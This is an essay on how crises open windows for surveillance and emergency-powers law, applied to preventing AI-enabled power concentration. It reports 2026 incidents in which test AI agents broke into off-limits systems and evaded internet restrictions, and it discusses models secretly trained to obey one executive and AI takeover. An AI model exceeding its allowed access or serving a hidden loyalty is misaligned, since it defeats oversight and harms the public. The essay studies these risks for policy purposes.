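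In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home. Richard Nixon had resigned over the Watergate scandal four months earlier, so many legislators already distrusted the presidency. The Senate set up an inquiry under Senator Frank Church. The Church Committee found, among other things, that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had copied telegrams between Americans and people abroad for decades.

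Nobody had an agreed bill ready. A few senators had already proposed warrants for intelligence wiretaps, and President Ford's attorney general, Edward Levi, produced a version in 1976 that did not pass. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) became law in October 1978, under President Carter. It set up a secret court whose approval the government normally needed before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The agencies accepted this partly because they wanted certainty, since a 1972 Supreme Court ruling had required warrants for wiretaps on domestic groups but left open the rule for foreign agents.

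This window stayed open for nearly four years, but only for some proposals. A much longer bill defining what each intelligence agency could do never passed, and after the hostage crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Congress had little interest in restraining the agencies. The FISA court still exists, as do the permanent intelligence committees that Congress created in 1976 and 1977. How much the court restrains surveillance is disputed. It refused only about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications in its first three decades, though its defenders say that judges often made the government revise an application before approving it.

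About a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Justice Department sent Congress a draft of what became the Patriot Act. It could move that quickly because its lawyers had wanted many of the powers for years. Congress had refused some of them in 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing. A House committee unanimously approved a more cautious version, but the House leadership replaced it overnight with a text closer to the administration's. President Bush signed the act on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks. One provision let agents search a home and tell the owner later in any kind of criminal case, and agents have used it mostly in drug investigations.

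The sceptics did win expiry dates for sixteen provisions. Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The other two, on business records and on wiretaps that follow a person from phone to phone, lapsed in March 2020 after several extensions.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents in June 2013 showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The government justified this under the business-records provision, one of the two that Congress had kept temporary. In October Senator Patrick Leahy, who had twice tried to narrow that provision, introduced the USA Freedom Act with James Sensenbrenner, who had steered the Patriot Act through the House. The bill failed in the Senate in November 2014, two votes short of the 60 it needed, when the rise of Islamic State was frightening many senators.

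The USA FREEDOM Act passed on 2 June 2015, the day after the business-records provision expired. A federal appeals court had ruled in May that the provision did not allow bulk collection. Senators who wanted to keep the provision in some form had to accept the Act's limits or go without it. Signé describes work by Herweg and colleagues that separates the moment when an issue gets attention from the moment when legislators decide. Snowden drew attention to the issue in 2013, and the expiry date forced a decision two years later.

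The ban on bulk collection of phone records has lasted. The Act did not change a separate power to collect foreigners' communications from American companies, including messages Americans send to those foreigners. Congress renewed that power in 2018 and again in 2024.

| Shock | Who had a draft ready | Time from shock to law | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying at home, exposed December 1974 | Nobody had an agreed text, though senators had proposed warrants | 46 months | The FISA court and the intelligence committees, with wide exceptions since 2008 |
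| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | The Justice Department | 45 days | Most of the new powers |
| Snowden's disclosures, June 2013 | Legislators who had tried to narrow the law before | 24 months | The ban on bulk collection of phone records |

The Patriot Act expanded surveillance powers 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Limits on surveillance took longer. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act became law nearly four years after the press exposed domestic spying in December 1974, and the USA Freedom Act became law two years after the Snowden disclosures of 2013. After an attack, delay looks dangerous, and the executive has hundreds of lawyers who can write a bill quickly. After a scandal, the agencies lose nothing from delay, because they keep their powers while Congress argues. In 2015, however, the agencies stood to lose something if Congress did nothing, because parts of the Patriot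 Act were due to expire.

A fourth case shows that exposing an abuse doesn't always lead to limits. In late 2001 Bush secretly let the NSA wiretap some international calls without FISA court approval. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005. Congress responded in 2008 with a law that legalised much of the programme and protected the phone companies that had taken part from lawsuits.

These few cases from one country can't show how much the drafts mattered. A president asking for new powers six weeks after 11 September would probably have got some even with a hastily written bill. But he might have got fewer, because Congress had already rejected some of them in calmer times.

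### Emergencies and democratic decline

Nine in ten national constitutions let the government declare a state of emergency, which usually gives the executive more power and citizens fewer rights for a time. The best-known test of its effect on democracies, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

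*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) describes a study that matched ratings of democracy by more than 3,000 country experts to records of declared emergencies. The ratings showed 54 cases of substantial decline or breakdown. The study allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. In 86% of the cases where an emergency coincided with a substantial decline, the democracy went on to collapse.

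The 75% is a relative increase. The sixty democracies had 54 declines over 43 years, which is about 2% per country per year, or slightly more because some were not democracies for the whole period. A 75% increase raises a 2% annual risk to 3.5%. Most emergencies therefore pass without a decline, but a country that keeps renewing one faces the higher risk every year.

It is unclear how much of the increase the emergencies cause. A president who is already weakening the courts is more likely than others to declare one, so his ambitions could explain both the emergency and the democratic decline. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), the first version of the study, estimated 59% and compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of serious illness and can also make it worse. The change from 59% to 75% between versions is another reason to treat the exact number with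 caution.

Studying natural disasters avoids part of the problem, because governments can't cause earthquakes. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, studied disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Basic human rights suffered more where the constitution made it easier to declare an emergency. More people also died where a declaration gave the government more powers, even after accounting for the number of people the disaster affected. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments used disasters as a pretext. But constitutions aren't randomly assigned, and a country that gives its president sweeping emergency powers may be badly run in other ways that lead to more deaths.

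The type of crisis seems to matter. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions*, a conference paper on consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018, found that democratic decline was associated with emergencies over domestic man-made events but not with those over natural disasters. A crisis involving AI would almost certainly be man-made. Peltz also found that abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

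The Covid-19 pandemic was the largest natural experiment in how governments use crises. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, report that 99 governments had declared an emergency by 10 May 2020. They concluded that political incentives largely explained which governments did so, and that many governments used the pandemic to restrict the press. But Kneuer and Wurster (2023), in *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, report that most democratic governments lifted their restrictions fairly quickly, and that the pandemic worsened existing weaknesses but did not itself drive the worldwide decline of democracy. An emergency law that is fairly safe under one president may therefore be disastrous under the next.

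The law review essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* questions whether emergency powers are the main route from terrorism to democratic decline. It tentatively attributes the decline to the growth of the security apparatus and the damage that terrorism does to democratic politics. The Patriot Act fits this explanation better than one based on emergency powers, because it was an ordinary statute and most of it never expired.

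In the United States, Congress has lost much of its power to end a national emergency. After Watergate, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 let it do so by a majority vote in both houses. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, it has in practice needed the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Presidents had declared 89 national emergencies under the Act by September 2025, according to UCF Global Perspectives' *Understanding Emergency Declarations* (2025). In December 2024, a bill to end each emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it cleared committees in both houses with one vote against. *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a campaign group that supports the bill, reports that nobody had reintroduced it in the next Congress. The bill is already drafted and has support from left and right, but no politician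 in power needs it.

### What followed the AI incidents of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that companies were testing accessed outside computer systems that were off limits to them. The most serious case was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. It met several of Birkland's conditions: it was sudden, the harm was clear, and staff at the leading companies were organised enough to publish their joint statement within weeks.

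The companies acted first. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, Axios reported, and stopped more of its work in September after another agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Managers chose to make these pauses and can decide when they end.

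On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is not a law. It does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, so each company chooses its own auditor.

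The federal government had been planning something firmer before the summer. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system under which officials could examine frontier models before release. After the incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the White House apparently endorsed what Trump called "self-policing" instead. Kingdon's framework explains this fairly well, since Washington had an alarming problem and several proposals, but the president did not want regulation.

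Some measures that look like responses had started earlier. Illinois's governor signed the state's AI audit law on 6 July, five days before the Hugging Face break-in began. California adopted AI laws in September, but its legislators normally have to introduce bills by February. They had probably drafted most of the text before the summer, though they can amend bills until the end of August. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating the leading AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

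| Measure | Started before the break-in? | Who gained a say | Effect on control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law, 6 July | Yes | Auditors and a state government | Spreads it |
| Company pauses, August and September | No | Company managers | Leaves it where it was |
| California's laws, September | Probably, as drafts | A state government | Spreads it, if the state enforces them |
| White House accord, 29 September | No | Auditors the companies hire, and board committees | Spreads information but not power |
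| FTC investigation, confirmed 30 September | Apparently | A federal agency | Limits companies but strengthens the federal executive |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | No | White House appointees | Centralises federal policy |

The FTC is a mixed case because Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025. An agency under the president's influence can restrain a CEO who abuses his power, but it can also put pressure on a company that refuses the president something. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates federal AI policy, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027. Gizmodo reported that Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the group.

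The accord gained some detail on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies. According to the White House, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December. They also aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. These are the first dates that outsiders can check, but nothing happens to a company that misses them.

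The accord's scope reflects what went wrong in July. The companies promise controls to stop their models getting into systems in unexpected ways and to watch for cyber, biological and chemical threats. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes the general aim as making sure that models "operate safely and as intended". An AI system that a chief executive has secretly trained to obey him would be operating as he intended, so an auditor looking for accidents could miss it. The accord apparently has no rule on whose orders a model may follow.

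The outside audits probably got into the accord so quickly because the idea was already familiar. Illinois had put it into law, and Amodei had called for outside evaluators inside the companies on 12 September. Nobody had a comparably familiar text on loyalty or one-person control. The accord also says governments may later turn its measures into law. If another incident makes Congress want to legislate quickly, the companies' own standards could serve as a ready draft.

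### What the next shock could do

Different shocks would favour different people. If an AI agent attacks a power grid, security officials will ask for secrecy and tighter access to the strongest models, which would let fewer people see how those models are used. The Canadian spy scandal of 1946 had a similar effect on the atomic energy bill. If a terrorist group uses AI in an attack, intelligence agencies will ask for the surveillance powers that Anthropic refused to support. If a rival country appears to pull ahead, the government might merge the leading AI companies into one secret national project. That could well make accidents less likely, but it would also create the exclusive access to powerful AI that worries Forethought.

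*Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, which examines 147 constitutions since 1816, argues that emergency powers give leaders a reason to invite crises that let them use those powers.

A failed seizure of power is the shock most likely to produce limits on one-person control. South Korea had one in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of five declining democracies reports that the public mobilised quickly, parliamentary staff resisted, and some members of the security forces hesitated. Yoon lost his office. Because the Assembly had survived the attempt, it could pass a reform in July 2025 barring soldiers and police from entering its building under martial law without the speaker's permission.

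Soldiers who obey one person without hesitation would remove one of the three things that stopped Yoon and make the other two much less effective. The main weakness in waiting for a warning is that a coup attempted with such soldiers is less likely to fail, and so less likely to leave a legislature that can learn from it. A failed coup by a president with ordinary troops might be the best warning anyone gets, but legislators would have to see its relevance to AI.

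Other warnings may be easy to explain away. If an auditor finds that a model favours the chief executive of the company that built it, the company can call this a training error, perhaps correctly, then fix it and promise to do better. In 1974 reporters and senators could point to files that officials had written about people they had spied on. An AI system with a hidden loyalty might leave no such files until it acted, and gradual changes, such as candidates chosen with biased AI, may never produce a single event that anyone can call a crisis.

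People who can't stop an emergency law might still get an expiry date written into it, as sceptics of the Patriot Act did in 2001. That date gave reformers their best chance in 2015. But an expiry date works only if the people using a power stop when the law lapses. The NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk because its staff and the phone companies obeyed the law. If the same crisis had given a president AI systems trained to put his orders first, the systems would carry on even if Congress let the law expire.

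## Dividing effort between now, later and the next crisis

The sceptics who got expiry dates into the Patriot Act in 2001 could not have known that reformers would use one of those dates fourteen years later. People who want to prevent AI-enabled power concentration are just as unsure which of their efforts will matter, and they have little money and few people. Different kinds of work lose their value at different times, which helps in deciding how to divide the effort.

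| Kind of work | When it pays most | What ends its value |
|---|---|---|
| Terms tied to a pending deal | The weeks or months before signature | The signature, until the deal comes up for renewal |
| General-purpose capacity, such as money, skills and contacts | Early, with several years left to use it | A deadline that arrives before anyone has used it |
| Drafts for use in a crisis | Before the crisis, with regular updates | A change in the technology that makes the wording useless |
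| Long research | At least five years before anyone needs the answer | An event that settles the question first |

### Choices for a funder, a researcher, a legislator and an employee

A funder can pay for all of these, but has to decide how long to wait for results. Longview Philanthropy asked for projects that produce useful work in months, though it was open to longer ones. Short projects suit work on the military AI contracts that may expire in July 2027. Ord thinks people working on transformative AI undervalue projects that take five years or more. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

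Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its researchers call a rough note, goes further and tentatively advises people working on problems such as AI-enabled coups to focus on futures in which AI research takes ten years or more to become fully automated. Stopping a person from seizing power achieves little if AI systems then seize it for themselves, and the researchers think an AI takeover is less likely if AI develops slowly. But they point out that people working on AI safety now have close ties to the leading companies. Those ties will probably matter less if governments or Chinese companies take the lead.

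Two of the researchers also guessed how likely it is that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources, assuming AI doesn't take over. Their guesses ranged from 13.5% to 25%, and were lowest if full automation comes around 2035. The differences are too small and the guesses too rough for a funder to choose a date based on them.

According to Robert Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord wants the field as a whole to prepare for every plausible AGI arrival date while each person specialises. He thinks the risk that AGI arrives before a five-year project is finished might cut the project's expected value by a fifth, or even by half. That loss is small if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one. One question that could take years to answer is what an AI system should do with an order that looks valid but that a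 court would later strike down. The weakness of Ord's advice is that nobody assigns the few dozen people in this field to different dates, so each of them has to find out what the others are doing.

A legislator has most leverage when the executive needs something from the legislature, as the Pentagon may need budget powers for its drone command. Between those moments she can pass small rules that would be useful in almost any future. For example, Longview suggests requiring agencies to keep conversations with government AI systems, and logs of what AI agents do, as official records. If officials later used AI to plan something illegal, investigators could find the evidence there. Longview would let judges control access, because the records could otherwise be used for surveillance. She can also keep bills ready for a crisis. Somebody has to reread them every year or two, but that takes much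 less work than drafting new ones.

Employees of AI companies have the least reason to wait, since automation may end their bargaining power. Staying quiet now in the hope of doing more from a senior post could pay off for the few whose judgement the company still needs, but most employees won't be among them. They could ask their company to publish its rules on whose orders its military models follow. Longview also wants companies to decide in advance what they would refuse to supply to governments and which public events would lead them to refuse.

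### A split of 100 units

Suppose a funder has 100 units of money, with the values from the earlier worked example. A unit is worth 0.08 in the early period, 0.10 in the middle period, when the ministry is negotiating, and 0.009 in the late period, when the army depends on the system. If the units pay for separate campaigns, the sum of their values is the number of right rules the funder can expect to win.

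On a short timeline, AI improves so fast that there is no middle period, so savings have no time to grow and the funder has to spend them late. On a long timeline, there is a middle period, and savings have grown by half.

| Units for early / middle / late | Short timeline | Long timeline | Share of the best possible result (short, long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 100%, 53% |
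| 65 / 35 / 0 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 69%, 70% |
| 65 / 25 / 10 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 69%, 61% |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 56%, 77% |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.9 | 15.0 | 11%, 100% |

Spending 65 units now and saving 35 achieves about 70% of the best possible result on either timeline. Saving everything is the riskiest plan, because it achieves only 11% of what was possible if the timeline turns out to be short, while spending everything still achieves 53% if there turns out to be plenty of time. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found a similar imbalance with a different model. A funder nearly certain of a medium timeline gained 40% by learning it was short, while one nearly certain of a short timeline gained only 20% by learning it was medium.

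Ord would object to choosing the 65/35 split just because it avoids a bad outcome. He told Wiblin that people often pick the plan they would regret least instead of the one that achieves most. With these numbers, the plan with the highest expected value is always one of the extremes. Saving everything is best if the chance of a short timeline is below about 50%, and spending everything is best if it is above. At a 30% chance, saving everything is worth 10.8 rules on average and the 65/35 split only 9.0, so hedging gives up about a sixth of the expected value.

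Two things weaken this objection. Credible forecasts fall on both sides of 50%, so a funder can't be confident which extreme is right. The example also works only if the hundredth unit achieves as much as the first, which is unlikely when the best campaigns get money first. But the 65 units spent early should go only to the few rules that would be right in almost any future.

Money set aside for the late period does badly in the table, but a crisis could change that. If a crisis raised the chance of changing a rule from 0.05 to 0.4, a unit spent late would be worth 0.072, nearly as much as one spent early. A separate crisis fund would still not be the best use of money on the long timeline, where ten units would win 1.5 rules in the middle period but only 1.1 in the late period. On the short timeline, the 35 saved units would already be available for the crisis. So a funder can prepare for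 a crisis by paying for drafts, which are cheap, without a separate fund.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, are more optimistic about spending late. They modelled a funder that buys research and influence to make advanced AI go well, and that may get a warning shortly before it arrives. A warning that let the funder spend 10% of its money over six months improved the result by 36% compared with no warning. If it could spend 20% over a year, the improvement was 56%. Their model assumes that money can still buy research and influence at that point, which is more plausible for making AI safe than for restraining a person who has already gathered great power.

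In their model, the best spending rate in the 2020s is between about 5% and 35% of the money each year, depending on how soon AI arrives and how hard the problem is. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses another model, in which it is best to invest everything for now if AGI is very unlikely this decade, and to spend about 3% a year once its expected date is within a few decades. The results differ partly because the forum post's model counts money left over after AGI arrives as valuable. A funder worried about power concentration should give that money little weight, since whoever had seized power could confiscate it.

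### Ways to act before knowing enough

Lawmakers can allow for an uncertain future by using a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The British army has depended on such clauses since 1689. Parliament now passes the law on military discipline again every five years and votes each year in between to keep it in force. If it lapsed, officers would lose their legal power to punish soldiers who disobey.

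An army of obedient machines would not need a discipline law, so Parliament could no longer restrain the army by refusing to renew one. The machines themselves would need an expiry date, for example by being built to stop accepting orders without a current code. Generals would reasonably object that losing the code could disarm them in the middle of a war.

A sunset clause can also end a check on power. After Watergate, Congress created independent counsels, prosecutors who could investigate the president and senior officials, under a law that would expire after five years unless renewed. Republicans came to resent the investigation of the Reagan administration, and Democrats the investigation of President Clinton. Congress let the law expire in 1999, which spared its members a vote against investigating presidents.

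This suggests putting expiry dates on powers but not on limits. Ord similarly prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because a pause implies that development will resume, while a moratorium continues until somebody makes a convincing case for ending it. For limits, a review clause is safer than an expiry date, because it makes people reconsider a rule by a set date but leaves the rule in force if they can't agree. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years, and it stayed in force after the 2015 and 2022 reviews both ended without an agreed text.

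A trigger commitment needs an event that everyone can see. In 2005 South Dakota's legislature passed a ban on most abortions that would take effect on the day the Supreme Court allowed states to impose one. The Court did so in June 2022, and the ban took effect the same day. AI companies have promised to act on events that are much harder to see, such as a model reaching a certain level of skill, and the companies themselves judge whether those events have happened.

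Anthropic kept one such promise in May 2025, when it tightened security and added safeguards against weapons misuse for the release of Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level that required them. But in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause training, before anything had forced it to pause. Pausing could have made the company lose its position, whereas the safeguards required little sacrifice. A law could use a trigger that outsiders can count, such as the number of armed autonomous systems an army has. Above a set number, any order to use them inside the country could require approval from two officials in different branches of government.

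Legislators can also grant a power in advance but allow its use only after an official makes a specified finding. In 2004, after the anthrax attacks, Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration permit unapproved medical products in an emergency once the health secretary had declared that circumstances justified it. Congress was under no time pressure when it set these terms. The secretary made the declaration in February 2020, and the agency used the power for Covid tests and vaccines. It also permitted hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a Covid treatment, and withdrew permission less than three months later when the evidence turned against it.

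How well such a power works depends on who makes the finding. Since 1974 the CIA has needed a presidential finding before it runs a covert operation abroad. In November 1985 it helped to ship missiles to Iran without one. President Reagan signed a finding afterwards, and his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed it. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring written findings and banning retrospective ones. A law on AI could let an inspector examine a company's training records once she makes a written finding that there is reason to suspect a model obeys one person. She would have to answer to someone other than the president, who might be the person the model obeys.

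The usual way to stop a leader from scrapping a rule is to require several parties' consent to cancel it. The media owner Rupert Murdoch accepted such a rule when he bought The Times of London in 1981, promising the British government that he would not dismiss the paper's editor without the approval of independent directors. A year later he pressed the editor, Harold Evans, to resign. Evans gave in, so the rule on dismissals didn't protect him.

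Murdoch had less success with a family trust that would have given his four eldest children equal control of his companies after his death. In December 2024 a Nevada court official rejected his attempt to rewrite it in favour of one son. In September 2025 the other three agreed to give up their interests for about $1.1 billion each. The trust had made the change very expensive but had not prevented it. People who want to protect a limit on AI should therefore look for guardians who can't sell their consent. A state attorney general can't personally keep a payment, but may still trade consent for jobs, as California partly did with OpenAI.

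### Objections

Early publicity could set off the scramble for power that 80,000 Hours warns about. But publicity about limits that apply to every contender should make them less afraid of one another. The danger is greater if the subject becomes partisan, since each side would see the other's safeguards as a grab for power. Longview refused to fund partisan proposals and asked applicants how others might misuse their results.

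Safeguards can also weaken one powerful group while strengthening another. Tighter security inside an AI company makes it harder for insiders to plant a hidden loyalty, but it also slows the spread of advanced AI to everyone else. 80,000 Hours expects tighter security to reduce concentration on balance. A registry of approved models is a harder case. An outside body would keep a digital fingerprint of each model so that anyone could check whether somebody had altered it. Longview lists this among defences against hidden loyalties, but warns that a state could use such tools to control what companies train. Sending the fingerprints to two bodies that answer to different people, such as a federal agency and a state attorney general, would reduce this risk. One test for any safeguard is to ask who would hold the most power if it worked perfectly.

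A determined leader may remove the safeguards others have put in place, but the attempt can serve as a warning if the rules make it public and give people time to react. The agreement between California and OpenAI does this to some extent, because the non-profit has to give the state 21 days' notice before it weakens its own control. A warning doesn't help if the leader no longer needs anyone who might react. 80,000 Hours concedes that if one developer gained exclusive access to overwhelmingly powerful AI, what followed would arguably be up to that developer. Work on safeguards would change nothing in that case, but that is no reason to neglect it in cases where safeguards might hold.

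### Whether most people should wait

80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but advises most people not to work on it directly for now. Badly executed work could backfire, few jobs exist, and the organisation isn't yet confident enough in any particular solution to direct many people to it. It asks them to keep the risk in mind instead, especially if they work at an AI company or in AI governance, where decisions about other things can accidentally shift power. It advises people who have poor judgement on sensitive matters, and nobody to correct them, to choose another problem. For people who are well placed, it thinks this work is pretty likely to be the best option, and it suggests working on AI that follows the law, audits for hidden loyalties, tools that help people reason and coordinate, and policies that spread access to AI.

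The strongest reason to doubt this advice is that waiting won't produce the missing knowledge. 80,000 Hours says that nobody knows what works because so few people have tried anything. If most capable people wait for proven solutions, few will be left to test any. A lawyer who changes field in 2030 may also need several years to learn how military contracts work. The advice dates from 2025, before forecasters such as Kokotajlo's group moved their forecasts earlier. Longview, by contrast, calls growing the field "a high-leverage intervention" and offered people about three months' funding to switch.

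Longview hoped to attract former military officers, legislative staff, law professors, economists and investigative journalists, many of whom have never worked on AI. This also suggests that many people may already be well placed to help. A reader of the career advice who thinks only AI specialists qualify would wrongly rule herself out.

The advice is still sensible for someone whose main contribution would be to publicise new ways of seizing power, or who would have to give up a good job with no prospect of another. It is too cautious for people whose ordinary work already relates to the problem. An auditor can learn to test AI systems for hidden loyalties, and a procurement lawyer can ask who may change a usage restriction after the contract is signed. Neither has to mention coups, and their work will be useful even if their fears turn out to be exaggerated.
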